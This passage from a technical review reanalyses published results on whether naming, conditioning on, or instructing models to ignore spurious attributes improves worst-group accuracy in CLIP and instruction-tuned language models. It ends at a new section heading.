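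Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tried two harder datasets, and group prompts did badly on both. In the first, BiomedCLIP (a version of CLIP for biomedical images) had to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy fell from 44.8% to 27.6%. Those percentages match 13 and 8 correct answers out of 29, so the whole drop may come from five X-rays. The second dataset, FMoW, has satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use in five world regions. Naming the region takes 310 prompts, and accuracy fell by around half, from 18.1% to 8.8% on the worst region and from 26.0% to 14.7% on average. A few images in one group can't explain this result.

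The 2026 figures are not a fully independent replication of the earlier ones. For ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report the same group-prompt scores as Adila and colleagues, to within rounding, on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On CelebA the averages also agree. The two papers list different prompts ("a photo of a waterbird in land" and "waterbird with land background"), which are unlikely to produce the same scores in all four cases, so these rows probably describe the same predictions. For ALIGN and AltCLIP, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues state that they took the baseline scores from Adila and colleagues.

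### Why ViT-L/14 holds steady in two papers and collapses in another

That leaves three separate results for ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, two show almost no change and one shows a collapse.

| Paper | Example of a group prompt | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | "a waterbird on a land background" | 25.7 → 27.4 | 62.1 → 72.4 |
| Adila and colleagues | "waterbird with land background" | 27.3 → 10.4 | 74.3 → 68.9 |
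| Zhu and colleagues | "a type of bird, a photo of a waterbird on land" | 26.5 → 25.4 | 27.0 → 66.9 |

Different model weights are unlikely to explain why the papers' results differ. The papers could have used different weights under the same name, since "ViT-L/14" describes an architecture that several organizations have trained on different data. But weights from a different training run would probably have changed the class-prompt results too, and on Waterbirds the three papers' class-prompt results agree to within 1.6 points on worst-group accuracy and 1.4 points on average accuracy.

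The three papers could also have used different rules for turning four scores into a class. None of them states its rule, and the choice can change the result greatly. In tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, the averaged group prompts of Trager and colleagues reach 64.2% on the worst Waterbirds group with ViT-L/14, against 10.4% for the ordinary group-prompt baseline. On ResNet-50, averaging does worse than the baseline, at 39.9% against 49.8%. Averaging would still not explain a score of 27.4% or 25.4%, since both are far below 64.2%. The weighted sum is also an unlikely explanation, because at CLIP's usual scale it behaves much like the best-prompt rule.

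The remaining explanation is the wording of the prompts. Adila and colleagues used bare phrases, while the prompts in the other two papers are closer to captions. This is an argument by elimination, because no one has run the three sets of prompts through the same code. But there is some evidence about how a change of wording could hurt performance so much.

The first clue is that the group the model fails on consists of waterbirds. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report the collapsed score as 10.44%, which matches 67 correct out of the 642 images in each waterbird group. No whole number of correct images out of the 2,255 in a landbird group rounds to 10.44%.

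The average also fell, from 88.7% to 70.7% in Adila and colleagues' results. If they weighted the groups by their shares of the training data, the mixed groups make up 5% of this average and could account for at most 5 points of the 18-point drop. Most of the loss would have to come from birds on their usual backgrounds. (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues give an average of 56.1% for what appear to be the same predictions, which fits a difference in weighting.) Less weight on the background could explain the loss on usual backgrounds but not the drop in the worst group, so there must be another cause.

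One possibility is that some prompts score high on every picture. Let m be the average embedding of all the images. The score of prompt t for an image u then splits into two parts:

⟨u, v_t⟩ = ⟨m, v_t⟩ + ⟨u − m, v_t⟩.

The first part is a fixed offset that comes from each prompt's wording and does not depend on the picture. With two class prompts, the difference between their offsets sets the threshold between the classes. With four group prompts and the best-prompt rule, a single prompt with a large offset can score highest for pictures it does not describe. If "landbird with water background" had such an offset, the model would classify waterbirds on both backgrounds as landbirds.

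Subtracting m from every image embedding removes the head starts. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues did this as a comparison for their own method, centering the image and text embeddings on their means. (Centering the texts lowers all the scores for a picture by the same amount, so it changes the ranking only through any later rescaling.) These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Model | Class prompts | Group prompts | Class prompts, centered | Group prompts, centered |
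|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 58.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 47.2 | 58.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 10.4 | 53.7 | 66.5 |

After centering, the collapse disappears. Group prompts beat class prompts by 12 to 13 points on all three models, and average accuracy is also 7 to 8 points higher. This is the most consistent benefit from naming the background in any of these papers. It suggests that ViT-L/14 encodes the necessary information but that group prompts without centering are a poor way to extract it.

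The uncentered group-prompt scores in this table come from the paper's main results because, for two of the models, the group-prompt row in its centering table repeats the class-prompt scores, apparently by mistake. If the main results use Adila and colleagues' prompts while the centered ones use the newer wording, the jump from 10.4% to 66.5% reflects the change in wording as well as the centering. The comparison between the two centered columns does not have this problem. Centering requires a set of images to compute the mean, but not their labels.

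A stronger correction, whitening, also equalizes the spread of the embeddings in different directions. It brought worst-group accuracy to between 46% and 52%, but average accuracy fell to between 52% and 55%, which is close to guessing when there are two classes.

### Wording and information change together

Replacing a class prompt with group prompts names the attribute, but it also lengthens the text, changes the words around the class name, and doubles the number of texts per class. A benchmark table records the combined effect of these changes, which can be misleading, as the CelebA results for ViT-L/14 show.

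Across the four papers, worst-group accuracy ranges from 66.9% to 72.4% with group prompts and from 27.0% to 74.3% with class prompts. The group-prompt results are roughly similar, but the papers reach different conclusions about whether group prompts help because they started from very different class prompts.

The low starting point belongs to Zhu and colleagues, who called the second class "non-blond hair", where Hasanebrahimi and colleagues wrote "dark hair". Their class prompts averaged 85.9%, so the group at 27.0% must be one of the blond ones. Each non-blond group contains around 40% of the images, and a failure of that size there would have pulled the average down to about 70%. In other words, the class prompts leaned towards "non-blond". Adding "a man" or "a woman" raised worst-group accuracy by 39.9 points, but part of this gain may come from moving the threshold between hair colors,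 which a user could also do without knowing that gender was a problem. (The words "non-blond hair" can't be the whole cause, since the group prompts contain them too.)

On Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues raised ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 43.5% by naming the background. Zhang and Ré got 47.0% with the same architecture by using the prompt "This is a picture of a" followed by the class name. Here too, changing the class prompt raised accuracy more than naming the attribute, although Zhang and Ré used group labels to choose their prompt.

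Separating the effect of a prompt's information from the effect of its wording would require equally long and natural prompts that name an irrelevant attribute or the wrong value of the spurious attribute. None of these benchmark tables includes such a control.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues varied the wording systematically, but for their own method, density-aware translation, which estimates how typical an image is of each group from a small set of reference images. In one test, they replaced "land" with five descriptions, such as "forest", "mountain" and "terrain", replaced "water" with descriptions such as "ocean", "sea" and "lake", and averaged the embeddings. When group labels were available for the reference images, the new wording changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by at most 0.3 points. On CelebA, where they used variants such as "woman", "lady" and "girl", the largest change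 was 0.6 points.

The variant without group labels, which uses the attribute descriptions to guess each reference image's group, was more sensitive. On Waterbirds, the broader set of descriptions raised worst-group accuracy from 64.0% to 74.7% for ViT-B/32 and from 63.7% to 69.0% for ResNet-50, and left ViT-L/14 almost unchanged at 79.6%. Average accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points for all three models.

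In another test on ViT-L/14, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues varied the sentence template and the noun separately. They combined three templates, including "A photo with a [...] background" and the bare noun, with three levels of detail.

| Words for the two backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy across the three templates (%) |
|---|---|
| "fluid" and "ground" | 67.4 to 68.7 |
| "water" and "land" | 79.8 to 82.1 |
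| specific terms such as "lake water" and "forest land" | 80.1 to 80.4 |

Changing the template made a difference of at most 2.4 points, while vague nouns lowered the score by 11 to 13. For this method, then, naming the attribute precisely matters more than the wording of the sentence around it. That conclusion should not be extended to plain group prompts, because this method's reference images correct much of the error that a badly worded prompt would otherwise cause. The paper does not report results for the plain baseline with varied group prompts.

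### Larger models, better data and several attributes at once

Most of these comparisons use the CLIP models that OpenAI released in 2021 and 2022, and newer, larger models might not have the same problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. They used only class prompts, so their results describe the starting point that group prompts are supposed to improve.

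The benchmarks were ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, an artificial dataset with two spurious attributes. Each UrbanCars image shows an "urban" or "country" car pasted onto an urban or country background, next to an urban or country object such as a traffic light or a cow, which makes eight groups. The table gives rank correlations across the models, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

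| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to be trained on better data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in the size of the image encoder. Over 26 such comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet, but lost 0.6 on the worst CelebA group and 4.2 on the worst UrbanCars group. The UrbanCars changes varied widely and were split almost evenly between gains and losses. In one series of models, accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as the encoder grew.

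Model size may do so little because larger models seem to get better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car. The correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 when both the background and the second object match the car, but 0.16 when both conflict with it. For the size of the training data, the corresponding correlations are 0.53 and 0.54.

Training data can matter more than anything in the prompt. A ViT-B/32 model trained on OpenAI's original data had a worst-group accuracy of 29.6% on UrbanCars, while one trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered web dataset, had 70.4%. Sarridis and colleagues also found an average of 78.7% for models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset of about two billion pairs, and 54.1% for models trained on an uncurated dataset of similar size. They attribute this gap to curation alone, which is too strong a conclusion because the averages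 pool different architectures.

On CelebA, the 11 SigLIP models averaged 87.0% on the worst group with class prompts. The best group-prompt score on CelebA in the papers above is 79.0%, from AltCLIP. The comparison is loose because Sarridis and colleagues described each class with several hair colors, but it suggests that changing models, when possible, may help more than naming the attribute. High ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a model. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst UrbanCars group.

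These conclusions also depend on the wording of the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 80 prompt templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. They describe the overall trend as the same, and the correlation is still much weaker than on ImageNet. But in their main analysis, a correlation of 0.19 for image resolution was statistically significant, so the finding that size is irrelevant on UrbanCars holds only for the original prompts.

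In UrbanCars, a class prompt can name a spurious attribute by accident, because the classes and the backgrounds are both called "urban" and "country". The prompt "a photo of an urban car" would partly describe the background. Sarridis and colleagues avoided this by writing "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for one class and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for the other. Group prompts for this dataset would have to combine a type of car, a background and a second object, which takes eight prompts even with one description per class. Each additional attribute with two values would double that number. A user who named only the background would leave out the second object, such as a cow or a traffic light.

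## Controlled tests with correct, wrong and inferred attributes

While developing PerceptionCLIP, An and colleagues altered photographs in known ways and compared prompts that described the alteration correctly, wrongly or with gibberish. The benchmark tables lack this kind of control.

### True, wrong and meaningless descriptions

The photographs came from ImageNet. The 13 alterations included turning the picture upside down, inverting its colors, blurring it and adding snow or fog. The baseline prompts named only the class, as in "a photo of a dog". The other prompts added a true description ("upside-down"), a wrong one ("upright"), random characters of the same length ("iaYo5n0Dli7") or the attribute value CLIP inferred. The addition was the same in every class's prompt.

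| Addition to the class prompt | Average gain (points) | Alterations with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| True description | 1.16 | 13 of 13 |
| Wrong description | 0.57 | 12 of 13 |
| Random characters | 0.64 | 10 of 13 |
| Inferred description | 1.17 | 13 of 13 |

(The 13 separate gains for the true description average 1.19, so the printed 1.16 is probably a slip.)

About half of the gain therefore doesn't depend on correct information, and it may not depend on a longer prompt either. The baseline used a single text per class, while the true, wrong and random conditions each averaged the embeddings of three texts, one of which was the plain class prompt. Averaging is known to help CLIP. On unaltered ImageNet, 80 general-purpose templates beat a single one by 1.6 points.

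The fairest comparison is between true and wrong descriptions, which have the same number of texts and similar wording. The true description scored higher for all 13 alterations, though only by about 0.6 points on average. This difference would be zero if CLIP's text embeddings were exactly additive.

The wrong descriptions were also rather mild, mostly words like "normal", "clear" and "upright", which fit most photographs on the internet. A vivid false description might hurt performance more.

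Two further tests differed in how much of the gain random text could reproduce. When An and colleagues combined two alterations, random characters gave most of the benefit, with 1.44 of 1.88 points for upside-down pictures with inverted colors and 0.70 of 0.80 for distorted grayscale ones. They also ran the full PerceptionCLIP method on unaltered images, using several attributes at once. Replacing the descriptions with random strings kept between 29% and 54% of the gain on ImageNet and four variants of it. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, real descriptions added 4.3 points and random strings took away 1.4, so the meaning of the words clearly mattered there.

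None of these tests involves a spurious attribute. An and colleagues altered every image, so an upside-down picture was no more likely to show a dog than a cat. Naming the alteration may help CLIP match an altered image to its class, but the tests contained no shortcut for naming to remove.

### How well CLIP infers the attribute

To measure attribute inference separately, An and colleagues altered a random half of the images and had CLIP choose between two descriptions, such as "upright" and "upside-down". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP's accuracy averaged 74.3% when the texts included class names and 73.8% when they said only "an object". With class names, accuracy ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for fog.

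Inferred descriptions worked as well as true ones, which is a little surprising. If they acted like the true description 74% of the time and like the wrong one otherwise, the expected gain would be about 1.0 point instead of 1.17. Perhaps CLIP mostly errs on pictures where the alteration is hard to see and does little harm. Waterbirds backgrounds are easier for CLIP, which identifies them with over 90% accuracy in every group.

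### What the heatmaps add

An and colleagues tested true, wrong and random descriptions on Waterbirds, but instead of accuracy, they measured which parts of the image most affected the classifier's score. They mapped these parts with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based technique, then used a segmentation model to separate the bird from the background and compared the average heatmap value in the two regions.

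With ViT-B/32, the bird's share was 62.8% with no background in the prompt, 62.6% with the wrong one, 62.3% with random characters and 66.3% with the correct one, so extra words alone did not raise it. This is better evidence than the ImageNet test that the information itself helps, because the background is a real spurious attribute.

However, a shift of 3.5 points in a heatmap is hard to interpret. The map shows which regions influence the score of the correct class, but a classifier can rely on the bird and still mistake a duck for a landbird. The shares are also averages over the whole test set, so they do not show whether the mixed groups benefited. The heatmaps used the true class and the true background, neither of which a user would have.

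### Two backgrounds or eleven

In PerceptionCLIP, An and colleagues first used two values for Waterbirds, "on land" and "on water". They then added nine more, ranging from places such as a forest, a beach or a street to things near the bird, such as flowers or a person. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Model | Class prompt | Two values | Eleven values |
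|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.07 (90.47) | 16.07 (88.78) | 35.71 (90.32) |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.28 (87.34) | 66.07 (89.80) | 60.33 (78.60) |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.79 (87.34) | 16.07 (82.98) | 41.07 (85.80) |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.64 (90.55) | 44.94 (86.44) | 61.12 (87.74) |

With two values, one model improves, one gets worse and two barely change. These figures come from the training images, which include only 56 waterbirds on land. The drop for ViT-B/16 corresponds to six fewer correct images, from 15 to 9.

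The gain for ViT-B/32 is better supported. Its class-prompt score corresponds to 87 of the 184 landbirds on water being classified correctly. For the worst group to reach 66.07% afterwards, at least 122 of them must have been correct.

For ViT-L/14, the two scores are nearly identical, but a different group fails in each case. The first score matches 25 correct out of the 56 waterbirds on land, and the second matches 475 correct out of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. In the second group the background matches the bird, so reliance on the background cannot explain the new failure. The classifier now seems to lean towards "landbird" in general.

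All four models do better with the longer list than with the class prompt, possibly because it describes the pictures better, since the land backgrounds in Waterbirds are forests. The gain may also come from averaging over more texts, and An and colleagues did not repeat the random-string control here. They also chose the temperature that worked best on each dataset, which favours their method. For ViT-B/32, the longer list did worse than the short one and lowered average accuracy by 11 points.

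*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) offers some evidence that the choice of words matters. It averages each class's prompts over a set of keywords, with no inference step. Relevant keywords such as "ocean" raised both worst-group and average accuracy on Waterbirds, and plain group names such as "water" helped less. Keywords that poorly matched the misclassified images, such as "bird", lowered worst-group accuracy, so adding more text per class was not enough to improve it.

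On CelebA, An and colleagues added attributes instead of finer values. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Class prompt | Gender | Gender and age | Gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.87 | 80.44 | 84.98 | 82.51 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.82 | 76.70 | 78.06 | 75.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.01 | 65.13 | 65.52 | 69.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 77.36 | 74.31 | 79.06 | 80.84 |

Although gender defines the groups, naming it alone lowered ViT-L/14's score by 3 points. Adding age then helped all four models, while adding race helped two and hurt two. Age and race may carry useful information about hair color. But each addition also increases the number of texts per class, from 2 to 4 to 12, so, as with the longer list of backgrounds, it is unclear whether the added attributes or the extra texts changed the scores.

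### Reruns on other models

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, reran PerceptionCLIP as a comparison for their own method. They used versions of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image-text pairs, and their class baseline used 80 templates. They tested coarse attribute values and a limited set of finer ones. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was:

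| Model | Class prompts | Coarse values | Finer values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34.55 | 57.25 | 46.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.93 | 55.45 | 66.67 |
| ViT-L/14 | 52.51 | 70.72 | 75.08 |
| ViT-H/14 | 41.28 | 45.02 | 66.82 |

This is the best result for conditioning so far. Even the coarse values help every model, and they also raise average accuracy by 4 to 12 points. The baseline already averages over several texts, so that averaging is less likely to explain the gains here. Finer values beat coarse ones for the worst group on every model except ViT-B/32, as in the original experiments, but their average accuracy is 3 to 7 points lower.

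On UrbanCars, coarse values raised accuracy by 5 to 16 points on images where only the background conflicted with the car. On images where only the second object conflicted, accuracy fell on all four models, by 0.4 to 8.8 points. One would expect this pattern if the prompts described only the background.

Peng and colleagues also tested gender prediction on COCO-GB, a subset of the MS-COCO photographs with equal numbers of men and women. CLIP may infer a person's gender from the surrounding scene. The table gives the difference between accuracy for men and for women, in percentage points.

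| Model | Class prompts | Coarse values | Finer values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Coarse values halved the difference on the two smaller models, but the difference was already small on the larger ones. Finer values were worse than coarse ones throughout. This is weak evidence about spurious attributes. The two classes are men and women, so a shift in the threshold between them could close the difference without making CLIP less dependent on the scene.

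Peng and colleagues also tested vivid false descriptions on two images, an albatross in a forest and a cat in the ocean. ViT-B/16 misclassified both with class prompts. Vague descriptions such as "with trees" helped somewhat, and detailed correct ones fixed both errors. False ones, such as a zoo or an art gallery, could worsen the results and introduce new wrong answers. Two hand-picked images are weak evidence, but they suggest that wrong descriptions can be harmful, even though those in the ImageNet test were not.

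### What conditioning adds to a list of group prompts

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report PerceptionCLIP next to plain group prompts, again as worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Class prompts | Group prompts | PerceptionCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 68.9 | 78.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 80.2 |
| Chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 27.6 | 48.8 |
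| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1 | 8.8 | 12.6 |

PerceptionCLIP beats the plain list in every row but scores below class prompts in two. The paper's Waterbirds comparison, which reports an even larger advantage (54.1% against 10.4% on ViT-L/14), is probably invalid. The PerceptionCLIP scores match group sizes in the training set (54.1% is 572 of 1,057, for instance), while the group-prompt scores match those in the test set.

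A small example shows where an advantage could come from. Take a picture of a waterbird on land, and suppose that "a landbird on a water background" is one of those prompts that score high on every image:

| | Land in the prompt | Water in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Landbird | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The best-prompt rule selects the prompt that scores 0.28 and predicts "landbird". Conditioning on the true background excludes that prompt, since only the two land prompts are compared, and the prediction becomes "waterbird".

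PerceptionCLIP has to estimate the background, and its prediction can depend on how it does so. With CLIP's usual factor of 100, the waterbird's probability is 0.73 given land and 0.05 given water, so the weighted sum classifies the bird correctly only if the estimate puts at least two-thirds of the weight on land. An estimate from these four scores puts less than half the weight on land at any temperature, because the 0.28 counts as evidence for water. An estimate from texts without class names could avoid this problem, but An and colleagues used the version with class names for their main experiments, including the group results.

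Conditioning helps most when it brings in a separate, reliable judgment about the attribute. Without one, its advantage over a plain list may come largely from the temperature, the number of texts and the wording.

### A cleaner experiment

Prompt wording needs particular care because it can change worst-group accuracy even when no prompt names the spurious attribute. *Cross-modality debiasing* (2024) tried several class prompts on CelebA with ViT-B/32, none of which named gender, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 49.2% to 75.6%. Adding "a" before "picture of [hair color] hair people" raised it from 67.1% to 75.6%, a larger gain than naming gender produced for any model in An and colleagues' CelebA results. *SAGE* also improves worst-group accuracy just by choosing a better template.

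A clean test would keep the model, images, template, number of texts and decision rule the same, and vary only whether the added words are true. For conditioning, it would compare the correct background, the opposite one and an irrelevant phrase of similar length. A full list of group prompts already contains both backgrounds, so it has no "wrong" version and would need a control list with an irrelevant pair, such as "in the morning" and "in the evening". If the decision rule has a temperature, the experimenters should choose it on separate images.

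*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) ran a similar experiment on image embeddings. It embedded a background picture and removed that direction from the embedding of a Waterbirds image. Only the choice of background picture changed.

| Background picture | Worst group, CLIP ViT (%) | Worst group, CLIP ResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 35.67 | 36.14 |
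| Random scene | 42.68 | 48.29 |
| Same class (land or water) | 54.83 | 66.82 |
| Same subclass (such as lake) | 57.94 | 71.34 |
| The image's actual background | 55.45 | 75.23 |

A random scene gives about a third of the gain from the actual background, so some of the benefit again needs no correct information. Most of it does, and on both models knowing whether the background is land or water provides the larger part of it. The same comparison for prompts would have taken little extra work, since An and colleagues had already written true, wrong and random background descriptions for their Waterbirds heatmaps and only needed to report the accuracy in each of the four groups.

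## Experiments that instruct the model to ignore the attribute

Unlike a group prompt, which adds the spurious attribute to the possible answers, an ignore instruction adds it to the question. The possible answers remain "waterbird" and "landbird", so this approach relies more on the model to understand the instruction and act on it.

### Four prompts on four datasets

Setlur and colleagues, whose theory of pretraining suggests that naming the attribute should help little, also tested the idea. Their four prompts asked for the class alone, for the class with an instruction to ignore the attribute, for both the class and the attribute, and for the attribute alone. CLIP classified the pictures in Waterbirds and CelebA, and Llama-2, Meta's 2023 language model, classified the texts in CivilComments and MNLI. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is a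 reference to a group such as women or Muslims. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word such as "no" or "never", which often accompanies a contradiction.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for each prompt, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Dataset | Class | Class, ignoring the attribute | Class and attribute | Attribute |
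|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 59.38 (91.97) | 61.37 (92.58) | 57.38 (88.15) | 90.55 (96.33) |
| CelebA | 77.69 (81.11) | 86.73 (90.28) | 78.54 (83.11) | 95.01 (99.15) |
| CivilComments | 59.25 (85.75) | 52.81 (87.41) | 54.29 (86.60) | 86.73 (92.70) |
| MNLI | 76.54 (84.79) | 77.95 (80.56) | 75.73 (82.91) | 92.37 (96.19) |

Setlur and colleagues conclude that naming the attribute does not improve robustness. They report a change of less than 1% when the prompt asks for the class and the attribute together, but the four changes in worst-group accuracy were −2.0, +0.9, −5.0 and −0.8 points, only two of which are smaller than 1 point. They also report no substantive effect from the instruction to ignore the attribute, although it changed worst-group accuracy by +2.0, +9.0, −6.4 and +1.4 points.

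The results for class and attribute together are also hard to interpret, because Setlur and colleagues list both as things to predict. If an answer counted as correct only when both were right, this task was harder than the others, and accuracy could have dropped slightly even if the model recognized the class better.

The 9-point gain on CelebA looks like a success for the ignore instruction. But average accuracy rose just as much, from 81.1% to 90.3%, and the gap between the two stayed at about 3.5 points. A classifier that had stopped relying on the attribute should have gained mainly in the groups where the attribute misleads it. A better threshold between the hair colors would explain the pattern more simply. (Setlur and colleagues describe gender as the class and hair color as the attribute, the reverse of the usual task. Accuracies of 99% for the attribute and 81% for the class suggest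 that the table follows the usual one.)

In any case, CLIP is unlikely to be obeying the prompt, since it cannot follow instructions. If text embeddings were additive, putting "ignore the background" after both class names would change no prediction. Any effect must therefore come from how the phrase interacts with the class name, as any other phrase might. *Cross-modality debiasing* gained 8.5 points on CelebA by adding the word "a", so wording alone could account for 9 points. The appendix examples from Setlur and colleagues include no ignore prompt for an image dataset, which makes this harder to check.

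Their class prompts alone reach 59.4% on the worst Waterbirds group, while the benchmark papers reported between 25.7% and 31.9% for the same architecture, ViT-L/14. Different wording or pretrained weights could explain this gap, which is much larger than the 2 points that the ignore instruction added.

The CivilComments experiment has no result for a prompt without an ignore instruction. According to the appendix, the prompt for the class alone already told Llama-2 to classify each comment "ignoring references to religion, race, and gender". The ignore prompt kept that phrase and added "You are not biased by references to religion, race, and gender." The drop of 6.4 points might show that repeating the instruction hurts performance, but it cannot show the effect of giving the instruction once.

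The drop may also have a cause unrelated to repetition. Some comments are toxic because of what they say about Muslims or women, so a model that disregards all such references could miss the insult. Ignoring the background in a photo of a bird, by contrast, loses no information about the bird. Average accuracy rose by 1.7 points while worst-group accuracy fell. Most comments in the dataset are harmless, so this pattern would be expected if Llama-2 had started to answer "safe" more often.

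That leaves MNLI, where a language model received the instruction and the attribute is easy to describe. Worst-group accuracy rose by 1.4 points and average accuracy fell by 4.2. The gap between them shrank from 8.3 points to 2.6, but mostly because accuracy fell in the other groups. Less reliance on negation words could produce this pattern, since these words predict the right answer in the matched groups. If so, the instruction had some effect, but with a considerable loss of average accuracy. However, the published examples do not include the MNLI prompts, so the MNLI class prompt could have the same flaw as the one for CivilComments.

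The table does not show that naming the attribute has no effect, because one comparison is contaminated, two use a model that cannot follow instructions, and one shows a small gain alongside a larger loss.

### Recognizing the attribute is the easy part

The last column of the table, which shows worst-group accuracy when models were prompted only for the attribute, is much more consistent. It ranges from 86.7% to 95.0%, compared with 59.3% to 77.7% for the class. For Waterbirds, CLIP chose between the prompts "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest". For CivilComments, Llama-2 answered separate questions about religion, race and gender.

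Setlur and colleagues repeated these tests on models of different sizes, including the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. As model size increased, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank for the attribute but stayed the same or widened for the class.

So overlooking the attribute is not why these models fail. Recognizing it helps with conditioning on the attribute but helps less with an instruction to ignore it, because recognizing a lake and discounting it are different abilities. To discount the lake, a model has to work out what its answer would have been without it. CLIP has no step at which it could do this, while a language model could do it as it writes out its reasoning.

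### Models that can follow the instruction

A fair test needs a model that follows instructions and an attribute that actually misleads it. It should also include examples where the attribute points to the right answer, since ignoring it could do harm there. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, built test sets that meet the last condition. Suppose that the attribute value s goes with the label y_s. They define its predictivity as

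ρ(s) = P(Y = y_s | S = s),

which is the share of examples with that value whose true label is y_s. Their texts came from MNLI, with the genre of the text (government, fiction or travel) as the attribute. MNLI has three labels, so at ρ = 1/3 the genre gives no useful information. They built test sets with ρ at 1/3, 0.9 and 0.1, and another in which each genre went with a different label 90% of the time. A model that ignores the genre should be about equally accurate on all of them, while a model that relies on it should do well only when the usual pairing holds.

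Lamb and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One baseline was the model as released, prompted with four worked examples that carried the same instruction. On new genres, the baselines tended to give the true label even when instructed to focus on the genre. The researchers conclude that these models do not change their behavior when asked to change their focus.

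This result is weaker evidence about ignoring an attribute than it sounds. The models failed to use the genre, whereas the usual problem is that models rely on a spurious attribute. Lamb and colleagues created the correlation between genre and label by choosing which MNLI examples to include, so a model that had never seen this pairing could not infer which label "fiction" stood for. A released model also had little to ignore, since nothing suggests that the models had learned this artificial correlation in pretraining.

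Their own method, Focus Instruction Tuning, trains the model to follow such instructions. The same text appears in training with different instructions, and the correct answer is the true label if the instruction is to ignore the genre and y_s if it is to focus on the genre. After training, the models were more than 80% accurate on new genres when the instruction was to ignore the genre or to focus on the content. Another baseline was trained on the same examples without the instructions. It was bound to struggle, because the correct answer for a given text depended on the missing instruction.

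The more interesting experiment used BBQ, a set of questions that invite a stereotyped answer. One question describes a man and a woman at an engineering interview and asks who raised a technical point. Stereotypes are common in pretraining data, so the attribute could mislead a model from the start. Lamb and colleagues trained on six social attributes and held out three. Accuracy was about as high on the held-out attributes as on the others, so the models had learned to follow the instruction even for attributes they had not been trained to ignore. This suggests that a model's training limits the effect of an ignore instruction more than any lack of information in the instruction does. However, all nine attributes are social categories in the same question format, so a model that passes this test might still fail to ignore an image's background or camera angle.

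They also checked whether the models got worse at unrelated tasks. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.4 for Mistral, and ratings of the models' answers to everyday requests barely changed.

*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) used another test of whether models follow the instruction, with models that combine text with images or sound. If a model ignores the colors and lettering of a movie poster when it predicts the genre, removing them should not change its prediction. The paper compared its trained method, in which the instruction controls how much each kind of evidence counts, with several baselines, including one that only prompts the model. The prompt-only baseline's predictions were unstable when the spurious features were removed, and its accuracy dropped sharply even when they were only partly suppressed. This suggests that the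 prompt alone did not stop the model from using the features. Ordinary fine-tuning had the same problems.

The test shows that the model relies on the poster's colors, but not that this reliance caused errors. If accuracy falls when the colors are removed, they were probably helping on those examples. Removing them may also damage other parts of the picture. The experiment lacks a set of movies whose posters suggest the wrong genre, with accuracy measured both with and without the instruction.

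To create training labels, Chung and colleagues needed a model to predict from superficial cues alone. They told it which cues to use, but they also restricted what it could see, because models may imperfectly follow instructions to focus on or ignore something.

### Warnings that name no attribute

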